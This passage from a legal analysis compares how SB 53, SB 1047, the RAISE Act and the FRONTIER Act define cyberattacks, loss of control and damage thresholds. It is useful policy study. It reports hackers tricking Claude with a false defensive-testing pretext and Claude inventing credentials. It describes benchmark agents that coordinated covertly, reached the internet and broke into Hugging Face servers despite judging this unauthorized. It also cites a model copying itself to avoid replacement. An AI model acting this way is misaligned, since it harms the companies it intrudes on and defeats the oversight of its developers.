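| SB 1047 | Covered if the target is critical infrastructure and the model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions | Covered if the target is critical infrastructure, or if the conduct would be a sufficiently serious crime |
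| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Covered | Covered |
| SB 53 as enacted, Illinois SB 315, amended RAISE Act | Not covered | Covered |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Not covered | Covered as a crime |
| FRONTIER Act | Covered if the model gives non-public help with a "cyber weapon" | Covered |

### Terms without definitions

SB 1047, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act all use the word "cyberattack" without defining it. A court would probably start from the ordinary meaning, which is clear enough when ransomware shuts down a hospital.

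Spying is harder to classify. Journalists and companies call almost any serious intrusion a cyberattack, but military officials often reserve the word for operations that disrupt or destroy something. In the military sense, an AI agent that quietly copied a company's designs would not have carried out a cyberattack. SB 53 also lists theft, and its definition of property includes intangible property, so a regulator could argue that the copying was theft. The developer would reply that nothing was stolen because the company still has its designs.

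The word "attack" also suggests a hostile aim. SB 53 covers conduct that would have been murder, assault, extortion or theft had a human committed it. Grammatically, that condition does not extend to cyberattacks, so a regulator need not show that a human doing the same thing would have had a guilty mind. A developer could still argue that a program with a different aim has not attacked anybody. Legislators could settle most of these arguments by defining a cyberattack as accessing or interfering with a computer system without the owner's permission. That definition would include spying and accidents but exclude tests in which a company pays people to break into its own systems.

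SB 1047 defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets whose loss would have a "debilitating effect" on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. The definition did not list industries. A regional hospital network would probably qualify, and a clothing retailer would not. A company that hosts software for thousands of other businesses might, but nobody could be sure until an attack showed how much depended on it. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act avoid this problem because neither limits cyberattacks to critical infrastructure.

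"Cyber weapon" is the least certain of these terms. A nerve agent has almost no innocent uses, whereas security staff use many of the same programs as attackers. On a narrow reading, a cyber weapon is a program built to do damage, such as ransomware or a self-spreading worm. A wide reading also includes code that exploits a single flaw, or an agent set up to break into networks. Neither reading easily covers an intruder who logs in with a stolen password. "Release" makes sense for a pathogen, but for a program it could mean publishing the code or launching an attack with it.

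The FRONTIER Act's rulemaking section requires the Commerce Department to set criteria for when a developer has substantially modified a model, but not for what counts as a "cyber weapon" or "cyberattack".

### Why expert help with hacking falls outside SB 53

SB 53 covers the risk of a model giving expert-level help to someone making a nerve agent, even if that person directs every step. The law's plain wording does not cover the risk of a model giving equally expert help to someone hacking into a power company if that person stays in charge, however many people might die.

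An earlier draft did not have this gap. In July 2025 the bill covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A separate clause covered serious crimes that a model commits with "limited human intervention". By September 5, legislators had moved cyberattacks into the clause on crimes, removed the reference to assisting, and replaced "limited human intervention" with a stricter condition, no meaningful oversight.

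Lawmakers gave no specific reason for the change. The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentioned only "narrowing and refining various definitions" in a list of amendments that responded to opponents' concerns. Anthropic provided technical assistance on the bill, and its author, Senator Wiener, held discussions with the trade group TechNet, according to the San Francisco Public Press. None of this shows who wanted the change or why. One possible reason is that "assist in a cyberattack" could describe almost any model that writes good code.

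A regulator who wanted to include human-directed attacks could cite some evidence that the legislature meant to cover them. The legislature's findings mention "malicious uses" and "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking". The committee's September analysis still explained the clause by noting that a frontier model can write the code for a virus, which is a form of help. When a legislator asked Wiener for the worst scenario he had in mind at a hearing on September 11, six days after the amendments, he mentioned models that "make it easier to shut down the banking system", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The press sometimes described the bill in similar terms. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* said that developers would have to test whether their models could "enable" cybercrime.

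The narrow reading is still much stronger. The legislature used "assistance" for CBRN weapons and left it out for cyberattacks a few lines later. Courts often treat the removal of words from a bill as a sign that legislators did not want them in the law. Advocates of stricter regulation also read the clause narrowly. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* summarized it as "autonomous cyberattack", and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) described it as covering "autonomous criminal activity such as cyberattacks".

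Most of the evidence of purpose also fits the narrow reading. A criminal who tells an agent to attack a bank and then leaves it alone is using the model maliciously, so the findings make sense even if the bill doesn't cover every attack that a person directs. Wiener's remark is harder to reconcile with this reading, but he was answering a broad question, and he said another example might not meet the bill's definitions.

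The gap is difficult to defend as policy. Its supporters can point out that programmers constantly ask models to find flaws in software, but the $1 billion threshold would have kept routine security work out of a wider clause, and SB 53 mainly requires developers to describe how they manage the risk. Supporters can also point out that the police can pursue a human attacker but may find nobody to arrest after an autonomous attack. However, the police can also pursue a person who makes a nerve agent, and SB 53 covers a model's help with that. The "assisted by" wording in Michigan's bill shows that legislators can still choose a wider clause.

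### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group of hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organizations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. In the ten days after detecting the campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities.

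The operators began each campaign by entering a target, and told Claude it was doing defensive security testing. Claude then mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. At its busiest, it made several requests per second, which no human team could have done.

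People kept the main decisions, approving the move from studying a network to breaking into it, the use of stolen credentials to get further into the network, and the final choice of data to take. In its shorter public account, Anthropic put the number of critical human decisions at perhaps four to six per campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude worked on an intrusion for one to four hours, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and analyzing a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

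The operators also had to check Claude's results because it overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, including credentials that did not work. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic described the campaign as "largely executed without human intervention", but also said the operators had "strategic supervisory roles". The campaign would probably fall outside SB 53 and the laws modeled on it, even if it had done enough damage, because SB 53 excludes attacks with meaningful supervision, and the operators chose the targets and could stop each intrusion before it began. SB 1047's clause on crimes would have fitted better because it covered conduct with "limited" oversight, which certainly describes this campaign.

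The result under the FRONTIER Act is uncertain. The group relied overwhelmingly on freely available security tools, and a developer could argue that running such tools does not amount to developing or releasing a cyber weapon. A regulator could point out that Claude wrote new code to exploit particular flaws. They would then dispute whether code written to exploit one flaw in one network is a weapon.

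### How much supervision is "meaningful"

None of the texts contains a test for meaningful oversight. Time spent is easy to measure but is a poor guide to control, since an officer who takes two minutes to approve an air strike still decides whether it happens. In the intrusion example, the operators of the espionage campaign contributed somewhere between 1 and 14 percent of the combined working time, but that share doesn't establish how much control they had.

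A better test would be whether a person knew enough to judge what the model was about to do, had a real chance to stop it, and used that judgment. The campaign's operators seem to have met this standard, since they reviewed findings before approving each major step. Somebody who clicked "approve" on every request without reading it would not. It is hard to prove whether someone met the standard. A developer's records may show that an approval came four seconds after a request, which suggests that nobody read it, but an approval after four minutes could mean either that someone reviewed the request carefully or that they were away from the computer.

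A regulator could also argue that an attacker's supervision never counts, because human oversight in AI policy usually means watching a system to prevent harm, whereas attackers watch it to make sure the harm succeeds. On that reading, SB 53 would cover most human-directed attacks. But the oversight condition would then exclude almost nothing, since hardly any billion-dollar cyberattack would have a protective overseer. The words "intervention" and "supervision" also don't imply a protective purpose.

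The ordinary reading is awkward too, because it makes coverage depend on how attackers manage their work. If two gangs used the same model to do the same damage, but only one checked the final step, SB 53 would cover only the other gang's attack. The developer can't control whether attackers check that step and may not be able to see whether they do.

The consequence is less serious for planning than for reporting. SB 53 defines a risk, so before release a developer has to consider what its model could do without supervision, even if most attackers would supervise it. Once a model can carry out a very damaging attack unattended, the developer has to address that possibility in its framework, and safeguards against it will often hinder human-directed attacks too. Reporting, however, depends on what actually happened. If spies used a model to cause $2 billion of damage while approving each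 major step, the attack would not count as harm from a catastrophic risk, and the developer would not have to report it on that ground.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that it had left off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking to measure the models' full ability. It had set up the test environment to have no direct internet access.

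OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to an unreleased research model. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on these kept trying other ways to get an answer. During training in May, agents had already found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. An internal team noticed signs of both, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Staff rebuilt the affected system, which incidentally erased the messages, and the tests resumed.

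By July 8 the agents were again exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On July 10 one of them found Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online. Over the following days, agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They were looking for solutions to the benchmark. Most already had the right answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the grading program to check how they had found those answers. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, so the intrusion didn't improve their scores.

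Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion. They disclosed it on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible, and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI later called the episode a "warning shot" and wrote that AI agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

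SB 53 applies its condition on human supervision or intervention to the conduct that makes up the attack, and on OpenAI's account no human directed the intrusion. That weakens the argument a developer might make that people were supervising throughout because OpenAI's staff had started the test, chosen the tasks and kept the power to stop it. Hugging Face's response cannot count as human intervention either, because then any attack that a victim resisted would fall outside the law. It also makes no difference that the main model was never released, because SB 53 covers risks from developing and using a model as well as from deploying it.

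Whether the intrusion was a "cyberattack" depends on the missing definition. Fortune (2026) wrote that the models were completing a task, not explicitly hacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. However, one agent's reasoning described the attack on an outside company as "arguably unauthorized", and another agent paused over the same problem until a third posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The intrusion may not qualify if a cyberattack requires malice, but it plainly does if unauthorized access is enough. The definition based on access suits SB 53 better, because a clause about autonomous attacks would cover very little if a regulator had to prove that a program acted with malice.

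Neither company reported deaths or anything near $1 billion in damage, so the intrusion was too small to count as harm from a catastrophic risk. But if only the conduct is considered, SB 53 covers this laboratory accident much more clearly than it covers a foreign state's espionage.

Under the EU AI Act, developers must report "serious incidents", which include serious harm to property. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that "property" here seems to mean physical objects, so developers may not have to report an intrusion that damages nothing physical. The European Commission tried to correct this in its guidelines by including serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". That wording clearly covers the theft of a model, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that breaks into somebody else's servers.

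### Cases B and C

SB 1047 expressly included a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure, so it would have covered the attacks in Case B if the 40 companies were power and water utilities. For attacks on clothing retailers, a regulator would have had to rely on the bill's clause on crimes committed with "limited" human oversight, which fits a gang that leaves most of the work to an AI agent.

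SB 53 probably doesn't cover Case B, because a criminal group is directing the attacks. If the group had instead given the agent a list of 40 names and come back a week later to collect the money, the attacks would probably count as autonomous. The group would still have chosen the targets, but oversight implies some attention after the start. Under the FRONTIER Act, the group's level of attention matters less if the agent wrote new ransomware for the attacks, since that would be non-public help with something most people would call a cyber weapon. If the agent used free tools and stolen passwords, the regulator would have to rely on the clause about autonomous attacks. Whether 40 attacks count as one incident is a separate question about the size of the harm.

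Case C is closer to the Hugging Face intrusion. Nobody at the developer chose the target, so the conduct meets the condition in SB 53, its New York and Illinois counterparts, and the FRONTIER Act. However, $5 million of damage is far below their damage thresholds. These texts list a model's escape from its developer's control as a separate harm.

The wording has a weakness. Suppose an engineer had noticed the agent leaving the test environment and let it continue to see what it would do. The developer would have behaved worse than in the original case, but could argue that a human was overseeing the attack and that the agent had never escaped the developer's control.

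## The other harms listed beside cyberattacks

If an event doesn't fit SB 53's clause on cyberattacks, a regulator can check whether it fits another harm the bill lists. The others are expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it; and a model evading the control of its developer or user. As with a cyberattack, the harm must also be large enough to qualify.

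| Text | CBRN weapons | Crimes by a model | Evading control | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Creation or use that causes mass casualties | Any crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence, with limited human oversight | Not a separate harm | Yes |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Creation or use | The same range of crimes, with no meaningful human intervention | Not a separate harm | No |
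| SB 53, Illinois SB 315, amended RAISE Act | Expert-level help with creation or release | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, with no meaningful human oversight | Listed | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Non-public help with development or release | The same four crimes | Listed | No |

### Help with CBRN weapons

SB 1047 covered a CBRN weapon only if it caused mass casualties. A radiological weapon that closed a business district without hurting many people would have had to fall under another clause. The June 2025 RAISE Act let property damage count as well. Neither bill specified how useful the model's help had to be.

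SB 53 doesn't define the "expert-level assistance" it requires. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from that September, gives the legislature's reasoning. A search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, the committee wrote, but a frontier model could combine that information and guide the user through making one. On this reading, "expert-level" describes the help, not the person receiving it, so help to a trained biologist counts too.

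The committee's evidence was suggestive at best. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students bypassed several chatbots' safeguards and within an hour had the names of four potential pandemic pathogens, methods for making them, and a list of companies that might not screen DNA orders. Nobody tried to make a pathogen, and no comparison group used only a search engine, so the exercise did not measure uplift. For chemical weapons, the committee cited researchers who altered a drug-discovery system in 2022 to reward toxicity and generated 40,000 candidate agents in six hours. But that system was built for a single field, and SB 53 covers only general-purpose models. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he had warned that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the ones that bill covered, or more so.

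In a statement on the New York State Senate's website, the RAISE Act's sponsors cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model, a general-purpose system, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of helping novices.

### Conduct that would be a crime

SB 1047 covered any crime in California's Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, as well as soliciting or aiding one, so legislators did not have to predict which crimes a model might commit. By July 2025, the draft of SB 53 had a shorter list: extortion, theft and any "serious or violent felony", according to an analysis that month by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final text lists only murder, assault, extortion and theft.

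The cuts excluded some very damaging conduct. Suppose an agent runs a refinery's control system with the owner's permission and deliberately starts a fire that destroys $2 billion of property but hurts nobody. The July draft covered arson because California classes it as a serious felony, but arson is not one of the four remaining crimes. The fire isn't clearly a cyberattack either, since the agent was allowed to use the system.

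Accidents are harder to classify because murder requires malice, theft usually requires an intent to keep the property, and SB 53 gives no rule for attributing a state of mind to a model. A court could imagine a human who did the same things with the same information, and look for signs of purpose in the model's written reasoning. If a hospital's AI agent miscalculated a dose and killed 60 patients, a careless human in its place might have committed manslaughter but not murder, so SB 53's clause would not apply. SB 1047 would have covered the deaths if the carelessness amounted to gross negligence.

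Autonomous ransomware fits two items on the list. An agent that breaks into a hospital network, locks the files and demands payment has carried out a cyberattack and committed what would be extortion if a human did it. Both items require that no human meaningfully oversee the conduct, so the extortion item doesn't cover Case B, where a gang directs the agent, either.

Listing the crimes separately helps more when it is unclear what counts as a "cyberattack." An agent that threatens to publish embarrassing documents it obtained lawfully may commit extortion without breaking into any computer system. If an agent impersonates a chief executive and persuades an employee to wire money abroad, it commits theft by false pretense, even though it never entered the company's computers.

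### New York's change of list

The June 2025 RAISE Act listed only two harms, CBRN weapons and crimes by a model. Legislators had already narrowed the second by changing "limited human intervention", in the New York State Senate's March version, to "no meaningful" intervention. Treating a cyberattack only as a crime was probably enough in most cases, because New York's penal law punishes computer trespass and tampering.

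The New York State Senate's June text treated loss of control as a route to harm. Developers had to describe how they tested whether a model could evade control in a way that made a critical harm more likely. They also had to report a model's unrequested autonomous behavior if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. This was arguably the more logical arrangement, because an escape matters mainly for what the model does afterwards.

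When the 2026 amendment replaced this list with California's, it added separate items for cyberattacks and evading control, and removed every crime except the four California names. It also copied California's phrase "theft by false pretense", although New York prosecutes that conduct as larceny. Governor Hochul's signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* reproduces, mentions safety frameworks, incident reports and a new state office, but gives no reason for changing the list of harms.

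### Evading the control of the developer or user

This item has no condition about human oversight, and it includes evading the control of a "user", who may be a criminal. Suppose the gang in Case B tells its agent to attack 40 companies, and the agent ignores the limit and spreads to 4,000. The agent has evaded its user's control, so the damage from the spread could count even though people directed the original attack. This is the only item on SB 53's list that helps fill the gap for human-directed attacks, and it applies only when the attackers lose control of the agent.

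A regulator might reply that such an agent has evaded its developer's control, because the gang must have defeated the developer's safeguards. That reading is strained, since the statute refers to the model evading control, and here the gang did so. It would also make almost every successful misuse of a model a loss of control, so the other items on the list would add little.

The committee's examples show how loosely people use the idea. One was a program that learned to play a boat-racing game and drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. It was pursuing a badly chosen goal, and its developers could see what it was doing. The other was a model that inserted its code into the computer meant for its successor to avoid being replaced, which is much closer to evasion. The committee acknowledged that experts disagreed considerably about the danger from rogue AI, partly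 because the evidence was still limited.

The texts also differ on when a developer must report a loss of control. SB 53 requires an incident to be reported as a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2025 draft also included financial or property damage. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act covers any loss of control, even if no one is injured. A developer would therefore have to report the Hugging Face intrusion as a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act but not under SB 53. SB 53 might still require a report if the agents had deceived the developer to get around its monitoring, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

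### SB 1047's catch-all

In AGORA's copy, SB 1047 ended its list with "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. A catch-all like this can cover harms that legislators don't foresee. In early 2024, for example, few legislators would have thought to describe hundreds of AI agents breaking into another company in search of test answers. Courts usually read general words at the end of a list in light of the specific items before them, so the clause would probably have covered an unforeseen kind of disaster but not discrimination or defamation.

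SB 1047's catch-all for unnamed harms had a drawback because the bill banned releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a developer cannot easily test for a harm that nobody has named. A catch-all would have been safer in SB 53, which mainly requires developers to explain their practices, but neither SB 53 nor the laws modeled on it include one.

These closed lists are also hard to update. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes each year to the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but its mandate doesn't cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce official raise its thresholds but not add a harm to its list. New York's new office may recommend changes to any part of the state's law, but only the legislature can make them.

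### Short lists and long lists

The American lists omit discrimination, deepfakes, election interference and most fraud against individuals. California's legislators knew about these harms. In its September analysis, the committee named deepfakes, bias and privacy violations among the risks that had already had real effects, and called widespread harm from malicious users and loss of control "less-established". It also cited research in which chatbots were more persuasive than people, especially when they had personal information about their audience.

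Severity explains the list better than the committee's own reason, which was that each harm it kept had required expert knowledge before frontier models. That reason fits the weapons clause, but the list also includes theft, which has never required an expert, and omits convincing fake videos, which once did. Discrimination usually happens through many separate decisions, and a manipulated election may cause no deaths or property damage, so a threshold based on deaths and dollar losses would exclude both even if the list named them. Fraud is on the list as theft by false pretense, but defrauding one family of its savings falls far below the threshold.

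Supporters argue that a short list is clearer and burdens developers less. In the announcement of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Obernolte's office, supporters promised protection from catastrophic risks "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". Other laws can still cover harms left off the list. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would preserve state laws that protect minors, laws that apply to everyone, and rules on how businesses use AI.

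Critics can object that the short list leaves out people AI is already hurting. The RAISE Act's sponsors invited this objection by citing scams run from Cambodia and surveillance in China as reasons for their bill. The June text would have excluded most of those operations because people directed them. A longer list might include the harms in an Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress (Fortune, 2026).

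The claim that short lists are clearer is only partly true. In a June critique of a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that loss of control, cyber and CBRN capability all "lack agreed evaluation methods". A developer may know that it must assess these risks but not how. A short list matters most where a government can suspend a model, because each added harm is another ground for suspension. Including election interference would add little burden for developers where the main duty is to publish a plan, as in SB 53, though legislators would need a measure of harm other than deaths and monetary damage.

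Developers that sign the EU code of practice must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Three of them, CBRN weapons, loss of control and offensive cyber capability, resemble the American items. The fourth is harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, in categories that include public health, fundamental rights and societal well-being. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organization, gives harm to democratic processes as one example, so the code covers a model that could sway an election, which none of the American lists in the table do.

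The open part of the code partly serves the same purpose as SB 1047's catch-all, but with less uncertainty. Before release, a developer identifies additional risks itself and must reduce any it finds unacceptable. Under SB 1047, it might have learned that it had missed a risk only from a court.

### The same definition as a liability shield

In February 2026, Senator Bill Cunningham of Illinois introduced a bill that used a covered-harm clause for the opposite purpose, which was to protect developers from liability for the harms it covered. SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), defines "critical harm" in nearly the same words as the June 2025 RAISE Act. To qualify for the protection it would have provided, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published a safety protocol, followed it, and published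 a report on the model. Developers could also meet the publication requirements by agreeing to follow the EU's safety rules or by giving a federal agency access to their models for testing.

When a bill uses the definition to shield developers from liability, every widening of it favors them. The June RAISE Act counted only crimes of intent, recklessness or gross negligence, whereas SB 3444 also included crimes of ordinary negligence, which would have protected developers in more cases. Under the condition about human intervention, a gang's close supervision of an attack takes the attack outside the definition. That helps the developer under a law like SB 53, but would have exposed the developer to an ordinary lawsuit under SB 3444.

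Even more strangely, a developer could face less liability for a larger harm. If its carelessness let an agent steal $900 million, the victims could sue for negligence, but if the agent stole $1.1 billion, the developer could escape liability because the theft would then count as a critical harm. A cap on damages or an insurance requirement would be a more sensible way to limit ruinous claims, because neither would reward a developer for causing a larger loss.

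OpenAI supported the bill, telling reporters that approaches like this "focus on what matters most: Reducing the risk of serious harm" (Quartz, 2026). That is a reasonable argument for limiting safety duties to extreme harms, but a weak one for limiting compensation for those harms, since their victims have lost the most. Experts interviewed by Fortune considered the bill a very weak approach to corporate liability and did not expect it to pass. It never left the state Senate, which sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

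## How large the harm must be: deaths, dollars and single incidents

These texts cover an attack of the right kind only if it kills or seriously injures enough people or does enough damage. Legislators have changed the thresholds several times, along with the rules for adding up the harm.

| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | A cyberattack or "series of cyberattacks" |
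| RAISE Act, June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion, to rights in money or property | No single-incident condition |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion, to "rights in money or property" | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" |
| SB 53 as enacted, Illinois SB 315, amended RAISE Act | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property" | "Single incident" |
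| FRONTIER Act | More than 50 | As in SB 53 | "Single incident" |

Anthropic's leaked draft has the same two figures as SB 53, Stanciuc reported. News coverage often failed to mention that injuries count as well as deaths, as in the Tom's Hardware headline *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. The California committee also left out injuries when it summarized SB 53 as covering "more than 50 deaths". But an attack on a chemical plant that badly burned 60 workers and killed none would meet the test.

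### Where the numbers came from

Between July and September 2025, California's legislators halved the number of casualties required, which made the test easier to meet, but they also narrowed the wording on property and on what counts as one incident. For cyberattacks, the narrower wording probably matters more than the lower casualty threshold, because hackers usually do financial damage and seldom hurt many people.

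Legislators did not explain the figures. The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes that answered opponents' concerns, and it names the exclusion for lost equity but not the new casualty figure or the removal of "scheme, or course of conduct". SB 1047 also contains no explanation for its $500 million figure.

Later drafters mostly copied California's numbers. New York did so when it aligned its law with SB 53, and Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company's threshold was "pulled directly from existing standards in California law". Mowshowitz, whose post reprints Cimino's statement, describes the thresholds as a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and the industry, which wanted them higher. That is the most likely explanation, and it means $1 billion has no special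 significance as the point where a cyberattack becomes a catastrophe.

The thresholds imply a dollar value for each person harmed. The July draft set them at 100 people or $1 billion, which works out to $10 million per person. That is not far from the roughly $13 million that the US Department of Transportation uses to value a life saved by a safety rule, but the similarity is probably a coincidence, since the thresholds count a serious injury the same as a death. The final text doubles the implied value to $20 million per person.

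The two tests are also alternatives, and a regulator cannot combine them, so an attack that killed 45 people and caused $950 million in damage would meet neither.

### Deaths that nobody can name

Hospitals are the most likely place for a cyberattack to kill people. When ransomware shuts down a hospital's computers, the hospital diverts ambulances and delays treatment. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) estimated that ransomware attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients in the United States from 2016 to 2021. SB 53 requires about as many casualties from a single incident as the study found in six years of attacks, although the study counted only deaths among Medicare patients.

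The estimate comes from comparing death rates, so it cannot identify which patients would have lived. A regulator who relied on the casualty test after a hospital attack would have to persuade a court that the attack killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, and might have only a death rate as evidence. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act defines serious injury. A stroke patient who lost the use of an arm after reaching a hospital an hour late would surely count, but a patient whose cancer treatment started three weeks late might not. For most cyberattacks, then, the dollar test will determine whether the harm is large enough to be covered.

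### What makes an incident single

SB 1047 let a regulator add up the damage from a series of attacks on critical infrastructure. The July draft of SB 53 allowed much the same because it covered a scheme or course of conduct, which plainly includes a gang attacking one company after another. The enacted text of SB 53 refers only to "a single incident" and doesn't define the term.

Insurers have argued over a similar phrase for decades, because many policies limit what they pay for each "occurrence". After hijackers flew two airliners into the World Trade Center in 2001, the leaseholder and its insurers disputed whether the attack counted as one occurrence or two, with billions of dollars at stake. In 2004, juries decided that it was one occurrence under some policies and two under others, depending on the wording.

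A court could count cyber incidents by their cause or by their victims. NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military hackers released in June 2017, spread from an update to a Ukrainian tax program and wiped computers at companies around the world. A court could treat it as one incident, because the hackers released one program that spread by itself, or as thousands, one for each victim.

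It is harder to say whether the 2023 thefts from users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program, were one incident or many. A criminal group found a previously unknown flaw and used it to steal data from more than 2,000 organizations, most of them within days. The group, flaw and method were the same each time, but the thieves had to break into each server separately.

The history of SB 53 favors a narrow view of what counts as one incident, because legislators removed language that covered a string of attacks. A regulator could answer that the incident must involve a model "engaging in conduct", and that conduct can go on for weeks and affect many victims. Counting by cause also makes practical sense, since an AI agent can attack hundreds of companies at once, and a rule that treated each victim as a separate incident would exclude the kind of attack that agents make easier. Attacks probably belong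 to one incident when the same agents carry out the same plan over a short period, but a developer could reasonably object that the statute contains no such test.

### What counts as damage to property

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define property to include intangible property, so the damage need not be physical. Both exclude "the loss of value of equity". If a company's market value falls by $5 billion after an attack, none of that loss counts. The exclusion is sensible because share prices move for many reasons and often recover within weeks.

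Other costs are less clear.

- Destroyed data and ruined equipment almost certainly count. A company owns its equipment, and its files and software are intangible property.
- A ransom payment probably counts as a loss of property, since the victim had the money and the attacker now has it.
- Recovery costs, such as hiring investigators and rebuilding servers, are the usual measure of damage to a thing that somebody can repair. Legal fees, call centers and credit monitoring for customers are further removed from any damaged property.
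- Lost revenue is the most doubtful. A factory that stands idle for a month has lost sales it expected to make, but it did not yet own that money.
- Stolen data is hard to value even if copying it amounts to a loss. The price that criminals pay for a set of medical records is far below what the hospital will spend on the consequences, and a stolen design may be worth billions to a competitor or nothing at all.

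Insurance disputes suggest how a court might treat lost revenue. When restaurants closed during the COVID-19 pandemic and claimed on their property policies, most American appeals courts held that losing the use of a building was not a loss of property. But those policies usually required "direct physical" loss or damage, and SB 53 does not.

A regulator could also argue that legislators must have thought "loss of property" included some financial losses, because otherwise they would not have needed the equity exclusion for share prices. A developer could reply that drafters often add an exclusion to be safe. The July draft that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed would have made the regulator's case easier, because "damage to rights in money" describes financial loss more naturally than "damage to, or loss of, property".

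Legislators could have settled most of these questions by borrowing the clearer definition of "loss" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. That definition includes the costs of responding to an attack and restoring data, as well as revenue lost because service was interrupted.

### The test applied to real attacks

None of the attacks from 2017, 2024 and 2025 described here is known to have depended on a frontier model, so they would all fail other requirements in the clause. They are useful only for judging how much harm the clause requires.

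The usual figure for NotPetya's damage is $10 billion, a White House estimate that the journalist Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018. The estimate has no published breakdown. Greenberg put the drug company Merck's loss at $870 million, but Merck later claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, so its loss alone might or might not meet a $1 billion threshold. The worldwide total would meet it even if the estimate were several times too high, provided that NotPetya was one incident.

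In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical bills for much of the United States. Its owner, UnitedHealth Group, paid a $22 million ransom and reported total costs of about $3.1 billion for the year. More than $2 billion was the direct cost of responding, and the rest was lost business. The direct costs alone would pass the test, but they include some extra medical spending that occurred because UnitedHealth suspended its usual checks on care. A developer would argue that this spending is not damage to property. But UnitedHealth's figure also leaves out the losses of hospitals and pharmacies that could not bill insurers for weeks.

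A cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks, starting in September 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates the severity of cyber events, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. Most of this was lost output at the company and its suppliers. Jaguar Land Rover's accounts for the quarter recorded only £196 million (about $260 million) in exceptional costs from the attack. The £1.9 billion figure comes from a model of the economy, and some of the lost output may only have been delayed.

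The 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face was important because of what the agents did rather than its cost, and no loss estimate has appeared. Jonathan Snow, a California emergency services official, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

| Attack | Only property destroyed or taken | With recovery and response costs | With lost revenue as well |
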